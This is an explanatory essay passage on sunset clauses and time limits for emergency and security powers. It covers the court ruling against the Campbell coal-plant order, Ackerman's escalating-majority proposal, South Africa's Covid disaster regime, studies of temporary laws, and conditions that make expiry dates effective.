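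On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the first Campbell order 3–0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges found no genuine, imminent emergency in the evidence, according to Jones (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*. They wrote that the department's reading of the word emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted by Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling (Howland (2026), in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

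The ruling came almost 16 months after the order, long enough for five 90-day periods, and more than a year after the order had expired. A short time limit gives little protection if the same official can renew the order faster than a court can examine it, though the ruling should make later orders of this kind harder to defend.

### A larger majority each time

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger limit in "The Emergency Constitution", a 2004 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. A president could declare an emergency alone for a week or two. A simple majority in the legislature could then extend it for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman reasoned that real emergencies would probably keep wide support and that a small minority could end the others.

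The rule would have blocked the renewal of section 215 in December 2005, when the House approved it by 251 votes to 174, or 59%, short of even the 60% step. But an 80% rule would also have blocked the reform of 2015, which won 79% in the House and 68% in the Senate. Some senators opposed that bill because it went too far and others because it did not go far enough. Under a high threshold, both groups' votes count against the power, even though not all of these senators opposed it.

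The most obvious objection is that just over a fifth of the members could end a power the country still needs, or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman could answer that a government facing a real disaster would rarely lose that many votes, and that ordinary laws would still apply.

The objection that governments would avoid the rule is harder to answer. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% after that. During Covid the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a parliamentary vote. It lasted just over two years. A frightened legislature could also avoid the rule by passing permanent powers in the first week, before a larger majority was required.

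Other critics objected to the powers themselves. David Cole, also a legal scholar, objected that Ackerman would let the government detain people for weeks without evidence against them individually. Even a good rule for ending such a power does not protect people detained before it ends.

### Research on temporary laws

Researchers cannot assign end dates to laws at random, so the evidence is rather weak. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. Sponsors may add end dates to the bills that face most opposition, which would bias a simple comparison, so Fagan and Bilgel modelled the choice of an end date together with the bill's fate. They found that an end date made a bill more likely to pass. This supports the worry about hasty laws, but the result depends on the model, covers one Congress, and does not show whether the additional laws were bad.

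Studies of anti-terrorism laws mostly compare individual cases. John Finn concluded in 2010 that end dates had done little to improve debate about these laws. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams were similarly sceptical of the end dates in Australia's laws in 2012, partly because some were set as far as ten years ahead.

Canada is a partial exception. In 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let two anti-terrorism powers lapse after five years in which the authorities had hardly used them. Parliament brought them back in 2013, but only after another debate.

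American states have more experience with end dates for agencies. Starting in 1976, about three dozen states passed laws that closed agencies unless the legislature renewed them. A 1982 survey by the campaign group Common Cause found that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies and closed roughly one in five. That rate is much higher than for national security powers, but many of the agencies were small licensing boards that few people would miss. The reviews took a lot of work, and about a dozen states later suspended or repealed their laws.

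### What makes an end date effective

In the American and British cases, an end date helped most when legislators had new evidence and someone other than the user of the power decided whether to renew it. An independent report is especially useful if it is due a few months before the vote, because legislators then have time to read it and draft changes. This also requires a reviewer that is able to work. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the oversight board, which left it without the quorum it needs to act.

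The power must also end if nobody acts. Legislatures can always move the date, as Congress did with the cockpit-alert deadline for Boeing's aircraft, and they are most likely to do so when a lapse would cause immediate chaos. A gradual ending can therefore be more credible than a sudden one. Because existing orders under section 702 continued, members of Congress could reject an extension in June 2026 without the intelligence agencies losing that surveillance overnight. The transition must also end, without quiet renewals, or the expiry date no longer limits the power.

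Legislators should be able to vote on each power separately, so that they can drop one that has failed and keep another that works. Keeping renewals out of spending and defence bills would also help, because members can't properly review a surveillance power if rejecting it means voting against soldiers' pay.
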